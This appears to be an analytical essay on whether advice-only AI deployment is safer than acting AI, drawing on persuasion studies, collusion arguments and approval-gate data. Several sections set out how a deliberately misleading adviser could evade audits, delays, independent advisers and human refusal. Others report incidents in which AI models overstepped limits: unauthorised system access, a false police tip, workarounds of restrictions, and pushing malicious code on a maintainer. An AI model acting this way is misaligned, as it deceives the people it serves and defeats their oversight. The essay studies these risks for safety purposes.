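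Armstrong and colleagues recognised a flaw in this approach, which is that separate AIs can predict answers other than the truth. They may also converge on whatever pleases the person asking. If the mayor has been praising the riverside site for months, both AIs can guess that "riverside" will be welcome without contacting each other. Developers often train AIs on people's ratings of their answers, which would push many of them towards pleasing answers at once. The paper's advice was to treat disagreement as an alarm, which holds up well because it doesn't require anybody to trust the advisers when they agree.

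AIs might also collude deliberately. In *Applying Superintelligence Without Collusion* (2022), the engineer Eric Drexler argued that people too readily assume highly capable systems would do this. To collude, systems need a shared aim, a way to find out that the others are willing, and confidence that none of them will defect. Developers can make each of these harder to achieve by training systems differently, giving them separate narrow tasks, restricting their memory and communication, and rewarding any system that exposes another's error. Adding systems also makes collusion more fragile, because one honest answer can defeat the deception. If each of five advisers independently had a 50% chance of joining a deception, all five would join only about 3% of the time.

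Yudkowsky had rejected this kind of scheme a few months earlier, in *AGI Ruin*. He expected sufficiently intelligent systems to coordinate by reasoning about one another's code, without exchanging messages, and so to behave like a single agent. If he is right, restricting their communication would achieve little. It is unclear how capable systems would have to be to coordinate this way, and Drexler's restrictions might still work for systems well below that level.

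The evidence on shared errors suggests a more ordinary problem. If similar training gave the advisers the same unwanted aim, each would give the same misleading answer without needing to negotiate. The 3% in the example holds only if their choices are independent, and the same condition applied to the 4 double errors in 10,000.

Drexler's lone honest adviser must also persuade the person it advises. In Tsuchiya and Baba's study, when four AIs were wrong and one was right, people whose first answer had been correct abandoned it 38% to 50% of the time. One dissenter among five protects a deferential user only if a single dissent automatically stops the decision.

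### What independence requires

Buying from two companies is a start, but *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on using AI to write and test software, calls vendor labels weak evidence of independence. Developers train on overlapping public text, build on one another's models, and tune their products against the same tests. An organisation should therefore choose advisers that differ in training data as well as vendor, though developers rarely disclose enough to make this easy.

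The AIs should also receive different instructions and information. If an insurer tells both to be suspicious of claims for water damage, both may refuse the flooded kitchen claim, and the two refusals reflect one decision by the insurer. Two AIs that see only the claim form and two photographs will both miss what an engineer's visit would have shown. Asking one to advise from the documents and the other to list the missing documents might reveal more than asking both the same question.

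Each adviser should answer before seeing the other's advice. People often break this rule without noticing, by pasting one chatbot's answer into another and asking whether it is right. The second AI may then simply endorse that answer, as people do. Ideally, staff should also receive both answers at the same time, since someone who has already accepted one recommendation may read the next only for confirmation.

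The surest test of independence is to measure the correlation between the advisers' errors on cases with known answers. If two advisers are each wrong on 20 of 1,000 such cases, and both are wrong on ten of them, then ρ is (0.01 − 0.0004) / (0.02 × 0.98), or about 0.49. Ten shared errors are too few to estimate ρ precisely, but enough to show that the advisers are far from independent. The organisation would need to repeat the test whenever a supplier updates its model.

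A less accurate adviser can be the better choice if it makes different errors. Suppose the second adviser is wrong 10% of the time but independent of the first. It would expose 180 of the first adviser's 200 errors, while an AI from another developer that is as accurate as the first, with errors correlated at 0.46, would expose about 106. The weaker adviser would also raise 980 false alarms, compared with about 106 for the other AI. At half an hour each, those 980 would take 490 hours to check, which may be too much for routine insurance claims but worth it for surgery. The weaker adviser could be a program with fixed rules, or a person who answers without having seen the AI's advice.

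## What remains when the adviser misleads on purpose

A mistaken adviser makes errors wherever its training or information is poor, and many of them are easy to spot or fix. An adviser that misleads on purpose can choose where to be wrong, waiting for a case in which bad advice will look sensible and the harm will come late and be hard to trace. The rest of the time it can give good advice, which builds the trust it needs for people to follow the bad advice.

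An AI adviser that misleads on purpose could arise by accident, for example because a false explanation can score better than a true one, as Yudkowsky points out. A criminal or a hostile government could also create one by tampering with an honest AI's training or instructions.

### Why averages overstate the protection

Suppose an organisation's safeguards stop two-thirds of the wrong advice in 9,500 of the 10,000 monthly cases in the running example. In the other 500 they stop none, because the harm takes years to appear or nobody can say what the right answer was. If 200 honest errors fall at random, about 190 land among the 9,500 cases and ten among the 500. The safeguards stop about 127 of the 200, so the organisation measures its protection at 63%. A misleading adviser could put all 200 errors among the 500 cases, which would reduce the protection to zero with the same error rate and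 the same safeguards.

The adviser may not need 200 errors either. One recommendation to hire the wrong security contractor could be enough, and if the adviser had been right about everything else that year, it would have an excellent reputation when it made that recommendation.

The 63% is still a fair measure of protection against mistakes. But an organisation that tests its staff with planted errors should include some that a person has designed to escape notice, and report the results for those separately.

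### The five benefits against a misleading adviser

Each benefit still makes a misleading adviser's task harder, even where the adviser can defeat it.

| Benefit | What the adviser must do to defeat it | What that costs the adviser | What survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay | Choose harm that appears late | It has to wait, and people may replace it or change their plans | A limit on the number of acts, but little early warning |
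| Reversal | Recommend permanent acts, or explain away the warnings | Permanent acts attract more scrutiny | A good deal, if people set the stopping rule without its help |
| Record | Mislead rarely, on questions with no clear answer | Each attempt stays on file | Strong protection against frequent deception, little against a single case |
| Answerable person | Make each act look lawful and ordinary | It has to give up any plan that needs an obvious crime | Refusal of blatant requests |
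| Independent advisers | Match the others, or persuade people to stop asking them | It loses most cases in which the others would be right | Most of the benefit if they really are independent, none if they share its aim |

Delay loses more of its value as a safeguard than anything else when the adviser misleads on purpose. In the running example, a slow pace limited the staff to 16 wrong acts because somebody noticed the fault after two days. If the harm takes more than a month to appear, all 160 go through. Waiting is risky for the adviser, because in any month its users may change supplier, update the model or drop the project. If the chance of that is 5% a month (an invented figure), a plan that needs one year has a 54% chance of surviving, and one that needs two years has a 29% chance. The adviser's odds are better if the updated model has the same aim and continues the plan.

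A trial protects people much less if the adviser helps to design it. The adviser might suggest watching patients on a new dose for two weeks when the damage takes three months to appear. In the earlier example of a plan with a trial, people would pay for the test, learn nothing, and end up as badly off as if they had ignored every warning. Somebody who has not consulted the adviser should therefore choose what to measure and for how long.

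Random audits are harder for the adviser to evade, because it can't know which cases the auditor will draw. The monthly check of 150 cases would almost certainly draw at least one of 200 errors, but it has only a 14% chance of drawing any of ten misleading recommendations, and a 1.5% chance of drawing a single one. Over a year, the check has an 84% chance of drawing at least one misleading recommendation if the adviser misleads ten times a month, and a 17% chance if it misleads once a month. These are the chances of detection only if reviewers recognise all the misleading advice they read. If they recognise only half of it, the 84% falls to about 59%. The adviser's stated reasons may not help them, since an AI can leave out what determined its answer.

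The record also helps against deception because a misleading adviser can't take back its old advice. Once an auditor knows what the adviser was trying to achieve, they may see how advice that looked harmless served that goal. A mistaken adviser's past errors may have no such connection.

Legal responsibility falls on the person who acts, and the adviser can plan around that by dividing a harmful plan among several people. A clerk who would never forge a signature may still add a new supplier to the payment system, a manager may then raise the supplier's spending limit, and a technician may give it an account on the network. All three have acted lawfully on advice that looked reasonable, and none of them has seen the whole plan. Compensation also becomes less certain when the harm appears late, because witnesses forget and legal deadlines pass.

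The hardest obstacle for a misleading adviser is a second adviser that is honest and makes unrelated errors. If the second adviser is right 98% of the time, it will be wrong in only about 200 of the month's cases. To stay hidden, the misleading adviser would have to predict which cases those are and mislead only in them. Or it could point out the second adviser's real mistakes for a few months, until the user stops subscribing to it.

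### What it costs to need human hands

Even very deferential people sometimes refuse advice or forget to follow it, and a long plan gives them many chances to do so. Suppose a plan has ten steps, people follow the advice at each step 80% of the time, and the plan fails if they skip any step. If the steps are independent, the plan succeeds only about 11% of the time. An AI that could take the steps itself would not need anyone to follow its advice.

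The protection depends heavily on whether the adviser can try again after a refusal. If it can recommend each failed step once more, in different words or to a different person, 96% of the steps succeed and the whole plan succeeds 66% of the time. Most organisations don't treat rejected advice as an incident. They could log every refusal where the advice would have done serious harm, and have somebody check whether the adviser repeats the recommendation.

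Because an adviser needs people to act, it also has to keep its harmful purpose for as long as its plan takes. An acting AI that behaves badly in one session out of a hundred can delete a database in that session. An adviser whose plan runs over ten sessions has to pursue the same end in all ten, which is unlikely if its bad behaviour comes and goes and it keeps no memory between sessions. This protection is missing when the plan takes only one piece of advice.

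AI systems have already tried to act through people. *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute's review of its own research, describes a cybersecurity test in the summer of 2026 in which a model went beyond its permitted actions to solve the challenge. Among other methods, it tried to persuade the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code. That model could contact outsiders, which an advice-only AI can't do. But the maintainer's position was close to that of anyone who receives an AI's advice, since the code would go in only if a person accepted it.

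### Whether advice is power enough

People worried that an AI could do harm through words alone before today's chatbots existed. In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom treat social engineering, or manipulating people into doing what one wants, as a danger even from a system that can only answer questions. Yudkowsky had tried to demonstrate this in 2002 by playing a confined AI in typed conversations with two people who were sure they would never release it, and both did. He never published the transcripts, and he lost two of three later games with more money at stake, so the demonstration mostly shows that people's confidence beforehand is a poor guide to whether they will resist.

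AI safety researchers have recently argued over whether misaligned AIs, whose aims conflict with those of the people they serve, would be far more persuasive than human advisers. Sceptics reply that rulers have long survived bad advisers. Politicians have trusted some technical advisers too much and others too little, which has caused plenty of trouble but has not destroyed democracies. Sceptics also ask for concrete examples of what an AI could persuade a government to do that a human adviser could not.

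The other side answers that rulers survived misleading advisers partly because they did most of the important thinking themselves. They asked whether the adviser was right and what he stood to gain, and they heard from his rivals. A capable AI might both advise a minister and summarise the minister's papers. If the minister reads a rival adviser's memo only in the AI's summary, the rival is no longer an independent source. The AI would not need to tell one catastrophic lie, because it could slant many small decisions, such as which human expert to stop inviting.

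In much of this argument, the AI earns trust by being useful and right in many fields, not by being eloquent. Busy people would then be tempted to defer to it on every question of strategy. Some sceptics accept this danger and object only to calling it persuasion. The distinction makes little difference for people who already follow most of the advice they get.

The historical comparison also leaves out scale. A corrupt counsellor misled one court, whereas one AI model may advise thousands of organisations at once. This lets it do more harm, but also gives more organisations a chance to discover the deception. If 1,000 organisations use the same misleading adviser and each has a 1% chance of finding it out, at least one almost certainly will. With ten organisations, the chance is about 10%. A misleading adviser therefore has a reason to pick a few important targets, and its victims have a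 reason to tell each other what they find, though companies often keep such discoveries quiet.

### What the persuasion experiments measured

The best evidence that AI can out-argue skilled people comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In three of the experiments, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. Nobody told them whether their partner was a person or an AI. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had helped choose the topics and prepared for about eight paid hours each. The debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points, and the AIs moved it 4.6 points further.

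In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with people who had chatted about something neutral, those who talked to professional fundraisers gave 6.6 pence more, and those who talked to an AI gave 21.3 pence more.

The AI's advantage came mainly from volume, as it made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers held it to the length and speed of a human debater, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had trained against it. This suggests that an organisation could easily reduce the risk by capping the length of the advice its staff receive. Some risk would remain, because the restricted AI still moved opinion by nearly ten points.

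The result most relevant to a misleading adviser is that false claims were about as persuasive as true ones. People's sense that their partner had made things up was also almost unrelated to how much it had (a correlation of 0.05). Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) found something similar in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, in which 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory with an AI. The AI could strengthen belief in the theory as well as weaken it, and people trusted AI more after a conversation that promoted the theory than after one that debunked it. But later corrections reversed the effect. Instructing the AI to use only accurate information also made it much less effective at promoting conspiracies, though this doesn't protect people from an adviser willing to disobey the instruction.

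People may also resist an AI's arguments less than a person's. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which an AI argued against participants' opinions on matters such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. Participants who believed they were talking to an AI argued back less than those who believed they were talking to a person, and they were persuaded more. Many saw no point in arguing with an AI because they took its position to be fixed.

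A longer field experiment, however, found that covert persuasion had little effect. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 people a chatbot for eight weeks. For some of them, the chatbot quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. This moved opinion by the equivalent of about 1 percentage point. Another group used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation, which moved opinion by 21 points.

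The gap suggests that secrecy limits an adviser's influence. A chatbot that has to wait for a subject to come up, and can't press the point when it does, gets few chances to argue. An adviser that argues openly has more influence but leaves its arguments in a transcript that an auditor can read. The effect of open persuasion may also fade. When Hackenburg's team went back to participants in the opinion experiments five to ten months later, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. Its effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months.

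Outside the laboratory there is little sign of powerful AI persuasion so far. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that if campaigns and intelligence agencies had superhuman persuaders, the effects should be visible by now. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, written for the research organisation Forethought, puts AI's overall persuasive ability somewhere between an ordinary person's and a typical professional's. Linch also gives a reason to think that ethical experiments understate the danger. Researchers from Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on a Reddit debating forum that posed as, among others, a rape victim and a trauma counsellor. The accounts were better at changing minds than about 98% of the forum's users. The same model, GPT-4o, had scored at about the 78th percentile when OpenAI paid raters to judge its arguments.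 The two measures differ, but a misleading adviser would not be bound by the ethics rules that limit university experiments.

Neither Hackenburg's experiments nor the eight-week study tested what a misleading adviser would need to do. Both measured opinions on public questions, where people often already have a view and some loyalty to it. People ask for advice because they don't know the answer. A claims handler, for example, has no prior conviction about the flooded kitchen for an adviser to overcome. This is probably why people adopted 73% of the wrong answers that Shaw and Nave's chatbot gave with a brief explanation, while eight weeks of hints about economic policy had almost no effect. The studies also fixed the AI's topic in advance, whereas a misleading adviser could choose which question to mislead on and when. Little money was at stake in Hackenburg's experiments, where the most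 anyone could give away was £1.

In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026) distinguishes persuasion, which offers reasons that people can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. The distinction matters less for people who defer to an AI, because they rarely inspect its reasons. The small effect of covert persuasion is good news for elections, but it is weak evidence about whether an AI could mislead a clerk who asks it which account to pay.

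### How trustworthy an adviser has to be

If people will follow the advice anyway, they need to know what kind of AI is safe to follow. Ryan Greenblatt's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, published by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research in February 2026, addresses a demanding version of this question. Deferring, in his sense, goes beyond taking advice and means letting AIs do virtually all the work of building their successors, managing the risks and deciding on strategy, because people have become too slow to do it themselves.

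Greenblatt sets two main conditions. The AIs must not be scheming, meaning secretly working against the people in charge while appearing loyal, and they must be aligned and competent on work that is extremely hard to check. An AI can fail the second condition without any hidden plan, for instance by giving shallow answers to questions where nobody could have graded its work. To meet that condition, it would need what he calls wisdom, which includes sound judgement in fields with little or no feedback. His rough target is an AI that does at least as well as a group of fairly virtuous human safety researchers, lets people correct it or shut it down, and stays that way through the equivalent of years or decades of work.

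Checking whether an AI meets this target is a large part of the difficulty. On some projects, people would need months or years to check the work properly. Greenblatt suggests testing AIs in fields where people already know the answers, or asking them to reproduce research that nobody has published. Developers could also train AIs under deliberately weak supervision and see how much worse they behave on tasks the supervisors could not check. But a scheming AI could recognise a test and behave well in it, so he assumes that developers have ruled out scheming by other means before they rely on such results.

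He considers an arrangement close to advice-only deployment in a footnote, where people keep the ultimate strategic decisions and AIs advise them on how to make them. He doubts that this would notably lower the requirements. He does think people could make the strategic choices for a while if AIs were trustworthy in every other respect, but this assumes that the people do the thinking, and it would slow everything down.

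His doubt seems right for decisions that depend on a single hard judgement. Suppose a company's board asks its AI whether a more powerful successor is safe to release, and nobody on the board can assess the evidence. If the directors will follow its recommendation, a false "yes" does as much harm as letting the AI release the successor itself. The board still makes the decision, but safety now depends on the AI advising honestly rather than acting safely.

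Honest advice takes more than true statements, because an adviser can mislead by leaving out an option or by answering a badly framed question as asked. Forethought's *Desired behaviour for AI advising humans on important decisions* (2026), an exploratory note, compares the advice its author hoped for with answers from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. In one scenario, the head of an AI company asks whether to pause development after some worrying test results. A good adviser would ask what evidence would make the company pause, point out that the rumours about rivals may be wrong, and suggest involving the board. The AIs mostly went straight into detailed strategic analysis. These answers need not be deceptive, but an adviser could give the same ones in order to mislead, and a reader of the transcript could hardly tell the difference.

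For longer and more ordinary work, limiting an AI to advice probably reduces somewhat how trustworthy it needs to be. To move a company's money to the wrong people over six months, an adviser would have to keep to its purpose, recover from refusals, stay consistent with other advisers and survive random audits, while relying on staff who would balk at an obvious crime. An AI with weak or intermittent bad aims might fail at this, even if it could have done damage in seconds with direct access to the accounts. The safety gain is largest when the plan needs many people and some of them never consult the adviser. It nearly disappears when one trusted answer settles the matter, so a board facing such a question would need evidence about the successor that did not come from its AI.

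## Whether an acting AI could have the same safeguards

An organisation could get most of the five benefits without limiting its AI to advice. Suppose an AI pays a company's invoices by itself. The company could delay each payment by two days, arrange with its bank to recall wrong ones, log every step, accept liability for mistakes and have a second AI check each payment before the money leaves. If that were as safe as having clerks carry out the AI's advice, advice-only deployment would have no safety advantage and would be slower. This is probably the most serious objection to advice-only deployment, because someone can accept every benefit described so far and still prefer the acting AI.

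### What an acting AI can copy

| Benefit | How far an acting AI can have it | What would still be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | Fully | Nothing, if the AI can't get round the timer |
| Reversal | Partly | Staff who can do the work when the AI is off |
| Record | Almost fully | Evidence of how often people would have rejected its decisions |
| Answerable person | Partly | People who would have to commit an unlawful act themselves |
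| Independent advisers | Fully | Nothing |

An owner can make an acting AI as slow as they like. In the running example, if an acting AI were limited to 500 cases a day and somebody noticed the fault after two days, it would have made 20 wrong decisions, the same number as staff who follow every recommendation. The owner can also vary the delay by case. The system could release a $50 refund at once and hold a $50,000 payment for a week, while a busy clerk may spend two minutes on each.

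Records and second opinions might even work better without people. Software can log every command as it runs, whereas a clerk may forget to record what they did. When two AIs disagree, software can stop the payment, but the participants in Lu and colleagues' experiments had to choose a side and did only slightly better than chance.

An owner would find it harder to replace the people who carry out the AI's advice. Without them, nobody can take over the work when somebody switches the AI off, and a harmful plan no longer needs people who might refuse to carry it out. Requiring a person to approve actions before the AI takes them restores part of this protection. Victims lose little legal recourse, since the owner is usually liable for what an acting AI does.

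### Safeguards that somebody has to switch on

Clerks are slow even when nobody has thought about safety, but an acting AI has a delay, logs or reviewers only if somebody sets them up and keeps them in place. If each of five safeguards had a 95% chance of working as intended (an invented figure) and failures were independent, all five would work in only 77% of deployments. In practice, one careless team may leave out several at once, so more deployments would have all five than this calculation implies, and more would have hardly any.

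But advice-only deployment also depends on a setting that can be wrong. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four tests in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts but left out some that it should have included. It didn't find the fourth incident, from January 2026, until August.

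An organisation could likewise believe that its AI only advises even though the AI has a working connection to the payment system. But it's easier to check whether an AI has such a connection than to check five safeguards and how they interact.

The same investigation shows how useful a machine's records can be once somebody reads them. Anthropic later widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million with signs of internet access. Claude reviewed those and found the four known incidents again, but no others as severe. No team of auditors could read that much about what a company's staff had done.

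### The false tip to Philadelphia police

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) covers less serious acts on real websites. In the best-known case, Claude Haiku 4.5 was told to make up example tasks on randomly selected web pages and perform them. On 18 July it reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder and submitted the tip form, writing that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description near a street named on the page. The page contained no description.

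The model's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive. They did not prohibit submitting forms, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic* (2026), a news article on the disclosure. Whoever wrote the instructions had tried to anticipate the dangerous acts but had missed form submission.

Of the five safeguards, only the record was clearly in place, and it didn't bring the tip to light until months later. Nothing delayed the form's submission, and nobody could withdraw a tip they didn't know about. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that the tip sat in Anthropic's logs until the company found it on 28 September, 72 days later. The police heard about it nine days after that and called the delay unacceptable. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026)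 reports that they then found the tip in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to investigators. The spam filter, which was unrelated to AI safety, had kept the tip from wasting a detective's time.

Anthropic has since switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its new monitoring works. *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (Rijo, 2026) reports the company's claim that the new tools blocked every case it described. A fully safeguarded acting AI therefore might not have sent the tip. But a company with more expertise in this than almost any other ran an acting AI for months without most of the safeguards, and an ordinary insurer or hospital seems unlikely to do better.

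The table lists the acts that Anthropic and the press described, and what a person would have had to do if Claude could only advise. The last column is a judgement that nobody has tested.

| What Claude did | What a person would have had to do | Would a deferential person do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Sent police an invented sighting | Claim to have seen someone they had not seen | Very unlikely |
| Filed 20 incomplete visa applications | Submit each form | Perhaps one, but hardly 20 |
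| Ran commands on a server through a software flaw | Enter the commands | Quite possibly, if they didn't understand them |
| Reached data protected by a token or a fee | Use the token or get round the fee | Possibly, if the advice made it look routine |
| Used link shorteners to get round a limit in its web tool | Shorten a link | Yes, with little harm |

The false tip is the clearest case for advice-only use. People know whether they saw a man near a particular street, so even someone who had followed every earlier recommendation would notice that following this one meant lying. The server commands are more like the command that deleted Lemkin's database, which a trusting user might have pasted in without reading. *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police* (Stan, 2026) cites a New York Times report for the visa applications, none of which the State Department processed.

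The comparison makes advice-only use look a little better than it should. Nobody would employ a person to perform made-up tasks on random web pages, so if Claude could only have advised, nobody would have carried out its suggestions in this test. Rijo points out that Anthropic did not give the number of incidents or the share of runs affected, so we don't know how often Claude behaved this way.

Anthropic described most of the acts as "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction when it can't complete a task as given. A timer or a spending limit is also a restriction, so an acting AI given the same safeguards might work around them too. An AI that only advises may suggest a way around a restriction, but somebody else has to act on the suggestion.

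### The reviewer who refused

In a more serious incident, during a UK AI Security Institute (AISI) test in July 2026, a person did stop an acting AI. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, a model tried to persuade an open-source maintainer to accept malicious code, and the maintainer refused. The testers had deliberately switched off some of the developers' safety filters and allowed internet access. Their general security monitoring caught the activity after it had started, and they shut down every run within an hour of the alert. The institute found no resulting harm, but warned that in several cases harm had been narrowly avoided and that avoiding it had depended on people being vigilant.

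This is good evidence that requiring human approval can work, but the maintainer was in an unusual position. They had not asked for the code and had no history of good advice from its author. Maintainers of public software expect strangers to send them bad code, whereas a clerk whose AI has been right 98% of the time expects the next recommendation to be right too.

### How often people approve

Coding agents provide better evidence on ordinary approval gates, because they may ask the same user for permission dozens of times a day. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97% of its requests to run a command or change a file but reject 39% of the plans it presents.

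The 97% approval rate does not measure how often users approve dangerous requests. If 2% of requests were dangerous, users could refuse all of those and still approve 97% overall. The 39% also does not show that people catch dangerous plans, since they may reject a plan because they wanted something else. Still, people seem to consider one large question more carefully than the hundredth small one.

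An experiment with 1,053 paid testers measured the follow rate more directly. Partway through a coding session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the one in the agent's permission request. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, so the follow rate was about 86%. Early in a session, testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands, but after 50 or more requests they stopped about 5%.

An AI reviewer judged the same commands and blocked 937 of them, or 89%, including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers caught six of the 116 it missed, so using both would have stopped 943. If their misses had been unrelated to the reviewer's, the testers should have caught about 16. At these rates, 173 of the 200 errors in the running example would get past a human reviewer, 22 would get past an AI reviewer, and 21 would get past both.

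Those last figures are too optimistic for most office work. The planted commands were obviously dangerous to anyone who read them, and Anthropic had designed its reviewer to look for irreversible or destructive acts, whereas a wrong refusal of a flooded kitchen claim looks the same as a right one. The testers also had nothing of their own to lose, though people with real projects at stake may not be much more careful. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with human approval contained a seriously harmful act that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the AI reviewer. Users had chosen which to use, so part of that gap may reflect the kind of work they were doing.

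An AI reviewer can also fail against an AI that is trying to get past it. Apollo Research, a safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding work, and the reviewer at first missed 12% of them. After Anthropic improved the reviewer, it missed 7%. The reviewer and the agent also come from the same developer, so they might share an unwanted aim.

Many users remove the human approval step. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off, and 62% of users have at some point bypassed the checks or told the agent not to ask again about a type of command. Anthropic's earlier engineering article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, attributes this to approval fatigue, in which people who keep clicking "approve" stop paying attention to what they approve. In August 2026, Anthropic made the AI reviewer the default for individual and small-team customers.

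### Whether overseeing an AI weakens the overseer

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that approval gates get worse with use. A person who approves an agent's steps has to follow its plan, judge each step as an expert would and stay alert for rare failures. But the more the agent does, the less the person practises these skills. In 1983, Lisanne Bainbridge called this an irony of automation, because operators do least when the machine works well and so are least prepared to take over when it fails.

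Mitchell and colleagues also describe how training could make the decline worse. Suppose a tired overseer approves any plan with a confident summary, and the developer counts each approval as a success. The next version of the agent may then write summaries that are more confident and easier to skim, and overseers may check even less. They present this as a possibility and have not measured it; their paper only reviews other people's research. Anthropic's testers caught fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, which is consistent with fatigue, but a single session can't show a lasting loss of skill.

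They consider the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns a page for the user to evaluate, while an agent needs permission for a step in a plan that is already running. That seems right, and it gives advice-only use a small advantage, because a person can finish thinking before acting on advice, though the advantage disappears if the person acts at once.

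Their remedies, such as planting known errors and having staff sometimes work without AI, would help whether AI advises or acts. They also recommend keeping people who benefit from an approval out of the decision. Mitchell and colleagues note that several of these measures keep working even when the overseer's judgement is failing.

### When every request gets approved

If people approve every action an AI proposes, requiring their approval is very similar to giving them advice they always follow, because they filter out no errors in either case. The most important remaining difference is what the AI can do without asking.

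An acting AI behind an approval gate has the passwords, and the gate covers only the actions that somebody thought to include. If the AI finds a way to send money that doesn't trigger a request for approval, the person is never asked. A gate that covered logins and purchases, for example, would have let through the form on the police website. An adviser has no passwords, so a person has to carry out anything it recommends.

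Approving an act also takes much less time than performing it. A manager who approves in bulk could get through a month's cases in an hour, whereas the staff need 20 working days. An owner could add a daily limit to the gate, but a manager under pressure could change that setting too.

People who carry out advice themselves may also learn facts they would otherwise miss. A clerk who phones a supplier to confirm a new account number may learn that the supplier never changed it, even if the clerk didn't doubt the AI or mean to check its advice. Someone approving an AI's action on a screen sees only what the screen's designers chose to show. This difference shrinks as people find quicker ways to carry out advice. A programmer who copies each suggested command into a terminal sees little more than one who clicks a button to approve it.

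### What advice-only use costs

An organisation that limits its AI to advice loses speed and scale. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes a software engineer who opens three or four sessions at a time and checks on them as needed, which he couldn't do if he had to type every command. Users at business customers that adopted Anthropic's AI reviewer completed about 25% more pull requests (proposed changes to a program). These users may already have been keener, and before adopting the reviewer they had approved the AI's commands rather than carried them out themselves, so the figure is only a rough indication of how much advice-only use would reduce their output.

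An acting AI with safeguards also loses some speed. In the running example, cases handled by staff wait about 100,000 working days in total. An acting AI that held every case for two days and then released it would reduce that to 20,000. But without a daily limit, all the errors still uncorrected by then would take effect together. An owner who wants the early warning of a slow pace has to accept most of the waiting.

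Accuracy suffers when people overrule an AI that is better than they are. The most thorough review, by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone in 2024, combined 106 experiments that compared people, AI and the two together. On average, the combination did worse than whichever was better alone. It usually beat people alone when they were better than the AI, but usually did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. In one task, identifying fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 55%, and the two together 69%. In another, identifying birds, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 81%, and the two together 90%.

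Later studies, such as the heart-sound study, have mostly found the same loss, but it isn't inevitable. In a 2025 trial with 92 physicians, Goh and colleagues found that doctors who used GPT-4 to plan treatment did better than doctors without it and about as well as GPT-4 alone. AI has improved a lot since then, so more tasks now probably resemble the hotel reviews than the birds.

In the running example, staff who rejected 7.3% of the good advice, as participants did in Shaw and Nave's first experiment, would reject about 715 of the 9,800 good recommendations. Even if only one in ten of those rejections led to a mistake as harmful as the AI's own, staff would add about 72 errors while preventing 40. This harm shrinks as people defer more. Staff who follow every recommendation catch none of the AI's errors, but they also never overrule good advice, so the organisation keeps all of the AI's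 accuracy and loses only time and wages.

### Whether anybody would choose the slower system

The essayist Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that systems that only advise will lose to systems that act. An acting AI doesn't have to wait for people, so its owner gains an immediate economic advantage. He also thought acting would make an AI more intelligent. A system that can choose which data to collect, which experiments to run and how long to think about a problem should learn faster than one that only receives what people give it.

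Steve Byrnes's *In defense of Oracle ("Tool") AI research* (2019) used the first of these arguments to defend advice-only AI. Byrnes agreed that people would be tempted to build agents, but argued that some more powerful and less safe design will always tempt them, so society has to agree on a limit at some stage. He thought advice-only AI would be the easiest place to set it. Outside auditors could at least hope to verify that an AI only displays things on a screen. They would find it far harder to judge whether an agent was cautious enough. He also thought that a rogue employee could easily remove an agent's self-restraint, but would have more trouble turning a system built only to answer questions into an agent.

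He labelled the post low-confidence and added in 2022 that it did not reflect his current thinking. The post also assumed that somebody had already built an honest adviser, so it doesn't cover advisers that mislead. A commenter objected that people who are technically in the loop may make little difference in practice, and that traders, for example, gain an advantage by removing them. An agreement covering all advanced AI would also be difficult because it would need to hold everywhere.

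Events have mostly matched what Gwern expected. Companies sell agents, customers switch off the permission checks, and a leading developer has replaced human approval with an AI reviewer as its default. But Byrnes's point about verification still holds for narrower rules. A regulator could require a licensed person to carry out every payment above a certain size, and could check whether an AI had access to the accounts. The rule would apply to every firm in the market, so none would lose customers to a faster domestic rival. Anthropic itself still recommends that people review Claude's actions when it makes high-stakes changes to live systems, where an extra hour's delay usually does little harm compared with a serious mistake.
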